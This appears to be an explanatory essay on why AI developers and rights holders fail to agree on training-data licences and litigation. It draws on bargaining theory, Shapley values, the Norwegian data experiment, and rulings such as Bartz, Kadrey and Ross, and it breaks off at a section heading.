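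*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a survey of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Both sides named the nearby districts they considered comparable for setting pay, and their choices were biased in their own favour. The bias was related to how often negotiations broke down. But as Autor notes, the answers could have been strategic, and something else about a district might have caused both the different lists and the strikes.

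Beliefs are even harder to observe in war, because leaders have reasons to misrepresent them. Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub (2016), in *Mutual Optimism as a Cause of Conflict*, therefore studied secret alliances, a source of private information that historians could document later. A state with a secret ally is stronger than its opponent realises, so when both sides have one, both are likely to overestimate their chances. Bas and Schub found that such pairs of states were more likely to fight.

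This finding supports the theory's prediction about private information, but it does not measure anyone's confidence. States may also seek secret allies because they already expect a war, so the alliances may reflect the danger rather than cause it. The finding also doesn't settle Fey and Ramsay's dispute with their critics over what counts as optimism.

### What each design can test

Each kind of study isolates a different part of the theory.

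| Design | What it can test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Identical files, random roles | Whether taking a side biases beliefs, and whether that prevents deals | How large the effect is when experts negotiate over real stakes |
| One player knows the amount | Whether private information prevents deals | Whether people in real disputes lack that kind of information |
| Offers compared with verdicts | How rejected terms compare with the result | What the parties believed, and what happens in cases that settle |
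| Secret alliances | Whether hidden strength goes with more conflict | Whether leaders were optimistic, and why they wanted allies |

The experimental evidence conflicts most clearly on the cost of fighting. In almost every model, higher costs make a deal more likely, but the 1993 motorcycle experiment found that the level of legal costs had no significant effect on settlement. Linda Stanley and Don Coursey (1990) found the same in a much simpler game. One explanation is that people judge fairness by the merits of the case and ignore the fees. In a separate 1995 experiment, Babcock and colleagues found that the effect of a wider bargaining range depended on whether the players were uncertain.

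Results are also mixed on whether better information helps parties settle. In Stanley and Coursey's game, the colour of a chip drawn from an urn decided the trial. Players who could sample more chips beforehand, and so estimate the odds better, settled more often. Thomas found no clear benefit from more accurate estimates. The 1995 motorcycle experiment suggests that more information could even do harm if it gives each side more material to interpret in its own favour. The results may differ because 27 pages of testimony leave much more room for interpretation than a sample of chips.

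In an earlier experiment, Coursey and Stanley (1988) tested the rules on legal fees. Pairs of students bargained over how to divide 100 tokens, and a random draw decided the outcome if they failed to agree. More pairs settled when the loser paid both sides' costs (the British rule) than when each side paid its own. Shavell predicts the opposite for optimists, but Coursey and Stanley told the students the odds, which left little room for optimism. Their result fits Posner's argument that the British rule encourages risk-averse people to settle.

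The findings on fairness are the hardest to fit into the models. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, found that bargainers with more biased ideas of a fair outcome had longer strikes. In the 1993 motorcycle experiment, the gap between the two sides' views of a fair settlement predicted failure to settle slightly better than the gap between their predictions of the judge's award. The no-deal condition counts only what each side expects to receive and pay, so it leaves out people who forecast the verdict accurately but can still end up in court because they reject a good offer as unfair.

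## Why do developers and rights holders put such different values on training data?

Unlike the students in the motorcycle experiments, who disagreed only about the judge's award, a developer and a rights holder may mean different things by the "value" of training data. They could mean what the data adds to the developer's product, what its use costs the rights holder, or what a court would award for copying it without permission.

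Suppose training on an archive would add $8 million to a developer's profits and cost the archive's owner $1 million in lost sales. If the developer won't copy the archive without permission, any licence fee between $1 million and $8 million leaves both sides better off.

Now suppose the developer is willing to copy the archive and defend a lawsuit. Both sides give the owner an even chance of winning $6 million, and a trial would cost each of them $1 million. The owner expects $2 million from suing and the developer expects to lose $4 million, so the fee has to fall between those figures. The owner's lost sales no longer affect the fee, because the developer will use the archive whether or not it signs a license.

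If the award were $40 million instead, the developer would expect copying to cost it $21 million. It would rather do without the archive, so the range for a licence would again be $1 million to $8 million. But a developer that had already copied the archive would pay up to $21 million to settle.

The award therefore sets the stakes of a lawsuit and affects the price of a licence when the developer might otherwise copy without permission. If the developer needs permission, the price depends on the developer's gain and the owner's loss. A difference between the two gives the parties a reason to trade, as it does for the buyer and seller of a house. But neither side can easily observe the other's figure, and each may be unsure of its own.

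### Ten archives that can replace one another

Suppose a developer has ten archives of very similar text. Any one of them adds 100 to the value of its product, and the other nine add nothing. Removing a single archive doesn't change the product's value, so each archive is worth 0 by this test, even though removing all ten would lower the product's value by 100.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint gain, gives a different answer. It credits each archive with the average amount it adds when the archives are added in random order. The first archive adds 100 and the rest add nothing. Each archive has a one in ten chance of being first, so its Shapley value is 10.

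In general, let V(S) be the value of a set of sources S. With n sources in total, the share of source i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ V(S plus i) − V(S) ],

where |S| is the number of sources in S and the sum covers every set that leaves out i. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) lists four properties that make this rule attractive. The shares add up to the total, equal contributors get equal shares, a source that never adds anything gets nothing, and shares from separate tasks can be added together.

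If the product needed all ten archives to work, removing any one would destroy its entire value of 100. Under the removal test, the ten would then be worth 1,000 in total, although there is only 100 to share. Each archive's Shapley value would still be 10.

None of these figures is a market price, which depends on whether the ten owners compete or bargain as a group. Because the developer needs only one of them, competing owners will undercut each other until the fee barely covers the seller's own loss. If they bargain as a group, they can ask for up to 100. A developer that says an archive is worth nothing and an owner who wants a tenth of the total may therefore agree on every fact about the product.

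### How much does particular data add?

The most direct way to find out how much data adds to a model is to train models with and without it. Norway's government asked its National Library for such evidence to help design a compensation scheme for authors. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (De la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting experiment on 17 models with 7 billion weights each.

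The researchers' base dataset contained 40 billion words and left out books and newspapers if publishers controlled the copyright. An extended dataset of 82 billion words included them. The researchers trained one model on each dataset, then trained the base model further on different parts of the publishers' material. They tested the models on 28 Norwegian-language tasks.

| Publishers' material used | Average change from the base model |
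|---|---|
| All of it, from the start | +6.73% |
| Nonfiction books and newspapers | +6.52% |
| Newspapers only | +6.37% |
| Nonfiction books only | +3.22% |
| Fiction books only | −1.40% |

Newspapers and nonfiction books seem to be partial substitutes, since their separate gains add up to 9.59 percent but together they produced only 6.52 percent. Nonfiction added 3.22 points on its own but only 0.15 on top of newspapers. Its Shapley share is the average of those two figures, about 1.7 points. A nonfiction publisher and a developer could each use a different one of these three figures to value the books, all from the same experiment.

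The figures are rough. Every selection got the same amount of extra training, so the combined model saw less of each kind of text, which may explain part of the overlap. The base model got no extra training, so some of each gain may not come from the added text. A novelist could also object to the tests, because fiction lowered the average score but made the models' writing more varied. The researchers say better tests of creative writing are needed.

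The publishers' material made very little difference when the researchers started from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mainly on English. Mistral may already have learned from similar text, or extra data of any kind may matter less to a model already trained on a lot of it. The same newspapers can therefore be worth much more to one developer than to another. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) lists this dependence on the buyer's other data as one reason data has no standard price.

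The results also led some rights holders to demand a new interpretation of earlier agreements, so the team removed about a billion words of newspapers from the dataset it had planned to release. Models trained without those words did about as well.

Jia and Nagaraj (2025), in *Cloze Encounters*, studied Books3, a pirated book collection that developers used to train many language models. They tested whether models could fill in a name missing from passages in 12,916 books, and used the pattern of publication years in Books3 to isolate the effect of being in the collection. Models did significantly better on books in Books3, especially the less popular ones. The effect may be smaller for popular books because models can learn about them from many other sources.

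Sag replies in *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance* that the reported gain of 21 to 23 percent reflects a very narrow definition of performance. Few customers pay for a model because it can recall characters' names. *Stacked from One* (2026) uses a broader measure, how well a model predicts text, and also reports worse results without Books3. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar comparison for the web. Its "data compliance gap" measures the effect of leaving out pages whose owners have opted out of crawling.

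### Who can find out?

The Norwegian experiment took 270,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one specialised chip running for an hour). It also needed the rights holders' consent and a national library's digital collection. Few publishers could pay for such a test, and publishers don't know what else is in a developer's training data, whereas the developer does and already has the equipment.

Shapley values are even harder to measure. An exact calculation needs a result for every combination of sources, and there are 1,024 combinations of ten sources and more than a billion of 30. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) says that the amount of computation hinders practical use. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* describes a way to estimate the values with less computation, by sampling 64 random orders of the sources and training small stand-in models. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work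 for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) suggests using small-scale tests to help buyers and sellers find each other, but leaves open how well the results would carry over to other kinds of data and models.

A developer that knows its gain better than the owner does has private information, as in Bebchuk's model. Suppose the owner thinks its archive adds either $2 million or $10 million to the product, with equal probability, and that licensing it would cost the owner $1 million. Demanding $2 million always succeeds and leaves the owner $1 million ahead. Demanding $10 million succeeds half the time, for an average gain of $4.5 million. The owner therefore demands $10 million, and half the time the developer refuses, even though both would have gained from a fee of $1.5 million.

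Developers have their own problem, which Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call the verification paradox. A buyer can't judge the data without examining it, but once it has a copy it may no longer need to buy one. Something similar happened at Meta, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025). In October 2022, Meta downloaded the pirate library LibGen to see whether its books were useful for training, and planned to license those or similar books if they were. In spring 2023, after failing to get licences, it decided to train on the pirated copies.

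### What does the use cost the owner?

The order comes from *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which 13 authors, mostly well-known novelists, sued over the training of Meta's Llama models. Judge Vince Chhabria, who ruled for Meta on the training claim, discussed three ways in which training might hurt an author:

- **Copies of the book.** A model might reproduce enough of a book to replace it. In this case, neither side's expert got Llama to produce more than 50 tokens from any of the authors' books.
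- **Lost licence fees.** The authors relied mainly on this loss, but Chhabria did not count it, because every unlicensed use would then count as harm. The fee also can't tell an owner the least it should accept for a licence, since the fee is what they are bargaining over.
- **Competing books.** People might use the model to write large numbers of similar books. Chhabria thought this could hurt lesser-known biographies of Lyndon Johnson, but perhaps not Robert Caro's.

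The last of these losses is the hardest to estimate because most of it lies in the future. Meta's expert found that Llama 3's release had no discernible effect on the authors' sales. Chhabria still thought it "possible, even likely" that Llama would harm book sales, according to the news report *Book authors made the wrong arguments in Meta AI training case*. Both could be right, because we can't infer from past sales how later models will affect future ones.

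Gans (2024), in *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, models this uncertainty. In the model, there is some probability that an AI product's customers can reproduce an owner's content without paying for it. This probability differs between owners, and nobody knows it until after the launch. If it turns out to be 20 percent, the owner's best price and revenue both fall by 20 percent. An owner who licenses content before the launch therefore has to set a fee without knowing how much revenue it will lose.

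### Negligible or indispensable?

Responding to a lawsuit by *The New York Times*, OpenAI wrote that any single source, including the *Times*, "is not significant for the model's intended learning", as Gans quotes it. OpenAI also told Britain's House of Lords that it would be "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials". These statements are consistent, just as each of the ten archives can be worth 0 while all ten together are worth 100.

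Barcott (2025), in *How the Emerging Market for AI Training Data...*, gives the rights holders' answer, which is that needing something doesn't excuse anyone from paying for it. He compares training data to food, since millions of people would starve without supermarkets but still have to pay the grocer. Barcott has a personal interest, because his own books are in Books3. Chhabria similarly said that if the works are as necessary as the companies say, the companies will find a way to pay for them. Meta expected generative AI to bring in between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion over ten years.

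This shows that developers could afford to pay rights holders a large sum in total, but it doesn't give a price for one book. Bread is cheap even though people need food, because many bakers sell it. The developers' argument has the opposite weakness, because a developer could tell each owner that their work is negligible and end up paying nothing for a collection it can't do without.

The argument also fails for data with no close substitute. *A Short Guide to Data Strikes and Conscious Data Contribution* accepts that larger training sets have reduced the effect of any one contributor. But as developers apply their models to more specialised work, they may depend on a handful of experts, especially for data to test the models. Those experts would have much more bargaining power than a novelist whose book is one of many in a training set.

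### What experts have told the courts

In early 2024, Anthropic submitted an opinion by the economist Steven Peterson in a copyright case. Peterson wrote that a competitive market in licences for training cutting-edge language models "would be impracticable", as Barcott reports. His claim concerns the cost of making deals as well as the value of the data.

Meta made both arguments in *Kadrey*. One of its experts testified that a single book changed a model's performance on standard benchmarks by less than 0.06 percent, which was "no different from noise", according to Futurism's *Book Worms*. The figure is better understood as the limit of what the test could detect. It can't be the typical effect of each book in a large collection, because 2,000 books at 0.06 percent each would add up to 120 percent.

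Even if a book improves a model's benchmark scores by only 0.06 percent, the expert's figure, it could still be worth far more than a licence costs. Meta expected at least $2 billion in revenue from generative AI in 2025, and 0.06 percent of that is $1.2 million. This isn't an estimate of what a book is worth, because nobody has shown that revenue rises in proportion to benchmark scores.

Meta's *Reply in Support of Its Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) also relies on the economist Michael Sinkinson, who argued that the market would fail. A language model needs an enormous amount of text, and each book adds very little. Authors usually hold the relevant rights, so a developer would need to negotiate hundreds of thousands or even millions of separate licences. If a book adds $300 to a product's value and a licence costs $1,000 to negotiate, the deal isn't worth making, even if both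 sides agree on the $300.

Meta tried to license books, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million. But publishers often lacked the rights, some apparently didn't reply, and only one proposed a price. Meta also complained of unrealistic demands, but the authors in the case said they were open to licensing and that Meta never approached them. Meta gave up on licences after confirming that LibGen already contained most of the works that certain publishers could offer. Because Meta had this free alternative, the failed talks are weak evidence that a market couldn't work.

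The authors' expert, Daniel Spulber, argued that Llama lets people create works that compete with theirs. According to Meta, he admitted that he knew of no book generated with a Meta model. Meta's internal messages gave the authors stronger evidence that books matter. One employee wrote that the "best resources we can think of are definitely books". Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* (2025), citing *The Atlantic*, quotes a senior manager's message that called books "more important than web data".

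The employees were trying to build a better model when they wrote these messages, so they had less reason to understate the value of books than Meta did in court. A low value helps a developer argue for a low price and against market harm. But the employees were discussing books in general, so their messages don't contradict the testimony about a single book.

### What have licences cost?

Public prices come in different units and cover different things. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas collected most of the following examples.

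| Seller and buyer | Date | Price | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarperCollins and Microsoft | November 2024 | $5,000 per title | Training on some nonfiction books for three years |
| News Corp and OpenAI | May 2024 | More than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's services | Current and past journalism |
| Reddit and Google | Early 2024 | $60 million a year | Users' posts |
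| Dotdash Meredith and OpenAI | 2024 | $16 million a year | Access to the publisher's content |
| Independent musicians and various buyers | By 2025 | €0.30 to €2 per track | Individual recordings |
| Video owners and various buyers | By 2025 | $1 to $4 per minute | Individual footage |

HarperCollins split the fee equally with its authors. At $5,000 a title, the $100 million that Meta discussed would have paid for 20,000 books. LibGen contains more than 7.5 million books, which would cost $37.5 billion at the same rate. That is over ten times the revenue Meta expected from generative AI in 2025. But a developer has no reason to pay the same for every book, because it would choose the most useful ones first and each further book would probably add less.

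### Training, retrieval and display

A developer can also use text without training on it. In retrieval, when a user asks a question, software looks up relevant text and adds it to the model's input. The product may then display a quotation or a summary, perhaps with a link to the source. A licence can cover any of these uses.

A developer can often substitute one old news article for another in training, but needs a recent article to answer a user who asks who won this morning's match. The developer can also record which article the software retrieved for each answer, but would find it hard to trace what one article contributed to a model's weights. Gans therefore suggests that negotiation may be possible for retrieval, even though his main model assumes it isn't for training.

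Some agreements deal mainly with what users see. The *Financial Times*'s April 2024 deal required ChatGPT to credit the newspaper when summarizing its articles. Yelp's newer agreement with OpenAI includes a button for requesting a quote, so someone looking for a plumber can become a customer through Yelp.

Rob Kelly, who hosts a podcast about the media business, has tracked 99 licensing deals. According to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026), the vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training. By September 2026, Kelly counted training as the emphasis in only about 40 to 50 percent. A deal can include training without emphasising it, so the fall may be smaller than it appears. Kelly sees the money moving towards the use of content when users ask questions, though he doesn't think developers have run out of training material.

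The $50 million a year that News Corp receives on average therefore pays for more than training. Meta argued similarly in *Kadrey* that its competitors' contracts might be for access or current information instead of copyright permission. Developers may pay for convenient access even to material that nobody owns, such as court opinions.

### Why published prices are a poor guide

Most prices are secret. Jia, Oala and colleagues found 73 publicly announced deals, 57 of which didn't disclose a price. The other 16 totaled $677.3 million, more than a third of it from News Corp's deal. Their count omits many deals. Jurcys and Fenwick (2026), in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, put the total at about 280 in April 2026. The HarperCollins price became public because Microsoft needed the authors' permission, and the Authors Guild revealed the terms.

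The legal dispute can raise or lower prices. Jia, Oala and colleagues linked four of the deals to litigation, where part of the payment may be for avoiding a trial. But a developer that expects to win on fair use won't pay much for permission, however useful the data is. In the example at the start of this section, the archive added $8 million to the developer's profits, but the developer would pay no more than $4 million for it.

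Published prices also leave out failed negotiations, including those in which the owner wanted more than the developer would pay. The owners who sign are often unusual. A large news publisher owns decades of articles and can license them in one contract, while a developer may need thousands of contracts to get as much text from books.

The price of a deal may not reflect what the people who made the work would accept. Of the 24 major deals that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas examined, only seven paid the original creators. Google pays Reddit $60 million a year, but the users who wrote the posts get nothing.

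## Why do they disagree about who would win in court?

A developer that has already copied a work will pay for it only if it thinks a court might make it pay more. Rights holders had brought 138 copyright suits against AI companies in the United States by 29 August 2026 (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States*, 2026), and they filed eight more in November (Harfield, *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, 2026). But when the law professor Jorge Contreras (2026) summarised the decisions on whether training is fair use, in July 2026, he had only three cases to list.

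### What the courts have decided

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued Anthropic over the books it used to train its Claude models. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that the training was fair use but that building a library of pirated books was not (Techdirt, *Judge Alsup*, 2025). The ruling should make authors less hopeful about winning if they object only to training, and more hopeful if their books came from a pirate site. The case settled before an appeals court could review either part of the ruling.

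Judge Vince Chhabria, who sits in the same federal district, ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta* two days later. Chhabria found Meta's use highly transformative, meaning its purpose was very different from that of the original books. The authors therefore had to win decisively on market harm, and they had no evidence of it, according to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026). But Chhabria also wrote that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, because a model can flood the market with competing works, a harm lawyers call market dilution. Contreras's summary is that such training is "usually not fair use, but due to poor lawyering" Meta won. The decision should discourage only authors who can't document any harm.

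The third case is older and involves a different kind of AI. ROSS Intelligence was a startup that wanted to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service. According to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model*, Thomson Reuters argued that ROSS got Westlaw's content through another company after being refused a licence. That company wrote about 25,000 memos as training examples for ROSS and based many of the questions in them on Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in a judgment.

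The trial judge found that ROSS had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes, and the Third Circuit upheld this on 29 September 2026. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026), Judge Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". ROSS had used the headnotes for a purpose very similar to that of Westlaw, which it hoped to replace, and some law firms did switch. She also noted that ROSS's system wrote nothing new and only found passages in existing judgments.

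This decision should make a rights holder much more confident if a developer has used its material to build a competing product. It should help a novelist suing the maker of a general chatbot much less. Trial courts in the Third Circuit, which includes Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, have to follow it, but those in New York and California don't.

The biggest case still has no ruling on fair use. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023, and Judge Sidney Stein in New York is now hearing its claims alongside those of other publishers and authors. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that both sides' arguments were before Stein in November 2026. Stein could decide fair use by summary judgment, a ruling without a trial when the important facts aren't in dispute.

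### How the same rulings support opposite forecasts

Suppose a novelist is suing a chatbot developer over training, and before these three rulings both sides would have given the novelist a 50 percent chance of winning. They also agree that a relevant ruling has a 70 percent chance of favoring the side that will eventually win, so each one multiplies the novelist's odds by 7/3 if it is for rights holders and by 3/7 if it is for developers. But the two sides interpret the three rulings differently.

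| Ruling | How the novelist counts it | How the developer counts it |
|---|---|---|
| *Bartz* | For developers | For developers |
| *Kadrey* | For rights holders, because the judge accepted market dilution | For developers, because Meta won |
| *Ross* | For rights holders | Irrelevant, because the AI was not generative |
| Novelist's chance of winning | 70% | 16% |

The estimates are now 54 percentage points apart. For the earlier $10 million claim with total trial costs of $2 million, any gap of more than 20 points ruled out a deal.

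Each side's reading favors its own case, though neither is absurd. Chhabria's remarks about market dilution did not decide *Kadrey*, so other judges can ignore them. But Law360 reports that copyright lawyers expect courts to test the reasoning in *Ross* in generative AI cases almost immediately, so that reasoning is relevant. Someone who ignored *Kadrey* and gave *Ross* a 60 percent chance of indicating the correct outcome would put the novelist's chance of winning at 39 percent.

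The rulings are public, so the parties disagree about who would win because they have different priors, not because either has private information. Citing *Kadrey* to the other side won't change its mind, because it has already read the ruling.

### Why the law leaves so much room

Fair use depends heavily on the facts. Two briefs filed with Stein in October 2026 show how much informed people can disagree about a single case. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, argues that training is not transformative, that there is a healthy market for training licences, and that knowingly using pirated material should weigh heavily against a developer. The law professor Matthew Sag, in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), argues that training is highly transformative, that licensing at the scale of the internet is impossible, and that market dilution is speculative.

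Both briefs cite the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, which made it harder to defend a commercial use that serves the same purpose as the original. The two sides disagree about the purpose of training. Learning statistical patterns in language has little in common with the purpose of a novel, but producing text that people will read instead of novels is much closer to it.

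They also disagree about the deals that developers have already signed. The Copyright Alliance lists some of these deals as evidence of a market that unlicensed training harms. Sag replies that developers may have paid for access, or to avoid a lawsuit, so the deals don't show that a broader market exists.

Judges disagree as well. Alsup compared authors' worries about competing books to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would create more competition. Chhabria thought this a poor comparison, because a child can't produce countless competing works with little effort. They also differed over piracy. Alsup considered the pirated library separately from the training, but Chhabria judged Meta's downloads by what Meta wanted the books for. The outcome of a new case may therefore depend partly on the choice of judge, which neither side controls.

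A judge can also change position. In 2023, Judge Stephanos Bibas largely refused to decide *Ross* without a trial because the facts were disputed. In February 2025 he revisited that decision and ruled for Thomson Reuters, as Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training* describes.

The parties to a lawsuit over song lyrics have had to revise their forecasts even faster. Music publishers say that Anthropic infringed the lyrics of 499 songs by training Claude on them and through Claude's answers, and that neither is fair use, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). Anthropic says that the training is fair use and that its users are responsible for any lyrics in the answers, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026).

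Judge Eumi Lee's comments at two hearings could have led each side to think she favoured its case. On 21 October 2026, she seemed open to Anthropic's defence and suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Nine days later, she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about the types of output in dispute, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

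Appeals courts normally settle disagreements like these, but *Ross* is the only appellate decision on AI training so far, and it may not be final. ROSS has asked all the active judges of the Third Circuit to rehear the case, complaining that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*.

Precedents from the same court don't necessarily help the parties predict who will win either. In April 2026, a Third Circuit panel found that a website's copying of building codes was likely fair use, as Law360's *3rd Circuit* (2026) reports. At the June hearing, ROSS's lawyer argued that because of this decision the judges should "summarily reverse" the ruling against ROSS, according to a transcript from the Third Circuit (2026), but they upheld it.

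### How confident are the parties really?

A confident legal brief is weak evidence that a party expects to win, because lawyers are paid to sound confident and a client with a hopeless case would want the same language. In *Ross*, the losing side's opening brief called its use of the headnotes "spectacularly transformative", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Ross Urges 3rd Cir. to Reverse First AI Training Fair Use Ruling* (2025). Fearon's point about costless announcements applies to legal briefs almost as well as to diplomacy.

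Both sides asked the trial court to let them appeal before the rest of the case was decided, which is more revealing. By then ROSS no longer disputed that the memo writers had copied headnotes, so the appeal was almost entirely about the law. If each side expected to win, each would have had reason to seek a ruling to persuade the other, as in Yildiz's model of waiting. But both might also have wanted to know the answer before spending more on a trial.

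The campaign around the *Times* case is even weaker evidence. In October 2026, OpenAI published excerpts from 20 briefs that support fair use, and accused the *Times* of seeking "an undeserved payday". Rijo points out that OpenAI included no briefs for the publishers. It also left out one from the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. The foundation argued that training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably isn't. A reader who knows that OpenAI chose the excerpts should barely change their forecast after seeing 20 of them.

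One of the 20 was from the US Justice Department, which told Stein that training on copyrighted text shouldn't expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. That counts slightly more than a trade association's brief because the government isn't a party to the case, but Stein doesn't have to agree with it.

Lawyers' assessments of the trend also tend to follow their clients' interests. Morrison Foerster's *AI Trends for 2026 Copyright Litigation* (2026) says a judicial consensus is developing that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative, with sharp disagreement on other issues. The firm has represented OpenAI. After the *Ross* appeal, the Copyright Alliance published *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026). These opinions may be sincere, but lawyers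 and trade groups choose their sides, so it's hard to tell whether taking a side biased them, as in the motorcycle experiment, or whether they already held these views.

### Different countries, different odds

A rights holder's chances also depend on where it sues. Germany and the United Kingdom have no general fair use defence like the American one, and courts in the two countries reached contrasting decisions a week apart in November 2025.

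In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters sued over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, which ChatGPT could reproduce when given simple requests. The Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA. It held that a model that has memorised lyrics contains copies of them, and that Germany's exception for text and data mining (the automated analysis of large collections) does not cover those copies.

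In the London case *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, a photo agency sued the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its main claim about training during the trial because it lacked evidence that the training had happened in the UK. It then argued that the finished model was an infringing copy. The High Court rejected that argument because the model's weights did not store the photographs. Getty did win a small part of its trade mark claim.

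The two courts considered different models and different statutes, so the rulings don't strictly contradict each other. Still, a developer that trains on very similar material could have a strong case in one country and a weak one in another. In Germany, evidence that a model has memorised a work may be enough. In Britain, a rights holder may first have to show where the developer made its copies, which the developer knows and the rights holder usually doesn't.

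### How the stakes are set

In most lawsuits for money, the claimant has to prove how much it lost. US copyright law lets an owner choose statutory damages instead, an amount the court sets for each work. The usual range is $750 to $30,000, and the maximum rises to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, meaning the copier knew it was infringing or recklessly ignored the possibility. To qualify for statutory damages, the owner generally must have registered the work before the infringement began or within three months of publication.

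The award depends on the number of works, not on how many copies the developer made or how useful they were. A novelist with one registered book and no measurable loss could win anything from $750 to $150,000. Most authors would still not sue alone because a copyright trial can easily cost more than the maximum award.

Class certification changes this by allowing a few claimants to sue on behalf of everyone in a similar position, so that one trial decides all their claims. The court in *Bartz* certified a class in July 2025, according to The Final Column's *AI Copyright Litigation Tracker* (2025), and the class eventually covered about 480,000 books. Suppose a developer thinks it has a 95 percent chance of beating a class of that size.

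| Award per book | Total award | Average loss with a 5% chance of losing |
|---|---|---|
| $750 | $360 million | $18 million |
| $30,000 | $14.4 billion | $720 million |
| $150,000 | $72 billion | $3.6 billion |

A developer with a 5% chance of losing a case, and an award of $30,000 a book if it loses, would risk a $14.4 billion judgment. If it cares only about its expected loss, it should pay up to $720 million, plus its legal costs, to settle. It might pay much more if the judgment would bankrupt it.

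A class action also magnifies small disagreements about the odds. With $14.4 billion at stake, each percentage point of disagreement is worth $144 million. If a trial would cost the two sides $50 million in total, a disagreement of about a third of a percentage point would be enough to rule out a deal. Risk aversion and the limit on what the developer can pay both make a settlement easier to reach.

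The parties may also disagree about the award. The maximum is 200 times the minimum, and a judge or jury has a lot of freedom to choose an amount in between. If the novelist thinks a jury will be outraged by piracy and the developer expects the minimum, their forecasts could be billions of dollars apart even if they agree about who will win.

Even the number of works can be uncertain. According to Rijo, the publishers suing OpenAI claim 10.8 million works and want damages for each article. Damages would total $8.1 billion at the minimum of $750 per work and $1.62 trillion at the maximum. But under the Copyright Act, all the parts of a compilation count as one work. If a court decided that every 100 articles belonged to one compilation, the minimum award would fall to $81 million.

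Music publishers have used the top of the range in a second suit against Anthropic. They are seeking $3 billion (Law360, *Music Publishers Fight To Keep $3B Anthropic IP Case Alive*) for more than 20,000 songs, or about $150,000 a song. At that rate, the most they could get in the case over 499 songs is about $75 million. The larger claim is also less secure, because on 4 November 2026 a judge dismissed the claims over the 20,000 songs but allowed the publishers to try again (Law360, *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*).

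### What only one side knows

Nobody knows how an appeals court will rule on generative AI. This uncertainty prevents a deal only if the two sides disagree about how the court is likely to rule. Some other facts are known to only one side, and models of private information apply to those.

| Fact | Who knows it first | How the other side can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Which works the developer copied, and where it got them | Developer | Inspecting training data and internal messages |
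| How often the product reproduces those works | Developer | Testing the product, or examining users' conversations |
| Who owns each work, and whether the owner registered it in time | Rights holder | Public records and publishing contracts |
| How many sales the rights holder has lost | Rights holder | Accounts and expert reports |
| How long the rights holder is willing to fight | Rights holder | Mostly by waiting to see |

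After *Bartz*, a rights holder's chance of winning depends heavily on how the developer got its copies. Suppose the rights holder would have an 80 percent chance of winning $10 million if the developer used a pirate library, but only a 30 percent chance if it bought the books. A trial would cost each side $1 million, and the rights holder makes a single settlement demand. A developer with pirated copies would pay up to $9 million to settle, and one with purchased copies up to $4 million.

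If the rights holder thinks there is only a 20 percent chance of piracy, it should demand $4 million, which any developer would pay. A developer with pirated copies then saves $5 million by keeping them secret. If the rights holder thinks the chance is 50 percent, it should demand $9 million, which brings in $5.5 million on average instead of $4 million. But a developer that bought its books would refuse and go to trial, even though the two sides would have settled if the rights holder had known where the books came from.

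Copyright owners have private information too, such as whether their works are registered, though much of it is on public record. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books, but only about 480,000 works qualified for the class after removing duplicates and works that didn't meet the registration rules and other conditions. At $750 each, that reduces the total from $5.25 billion to $360 million. Owners can check their own records much more easily than a developer can check seven million files.

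### What discovery has revealed

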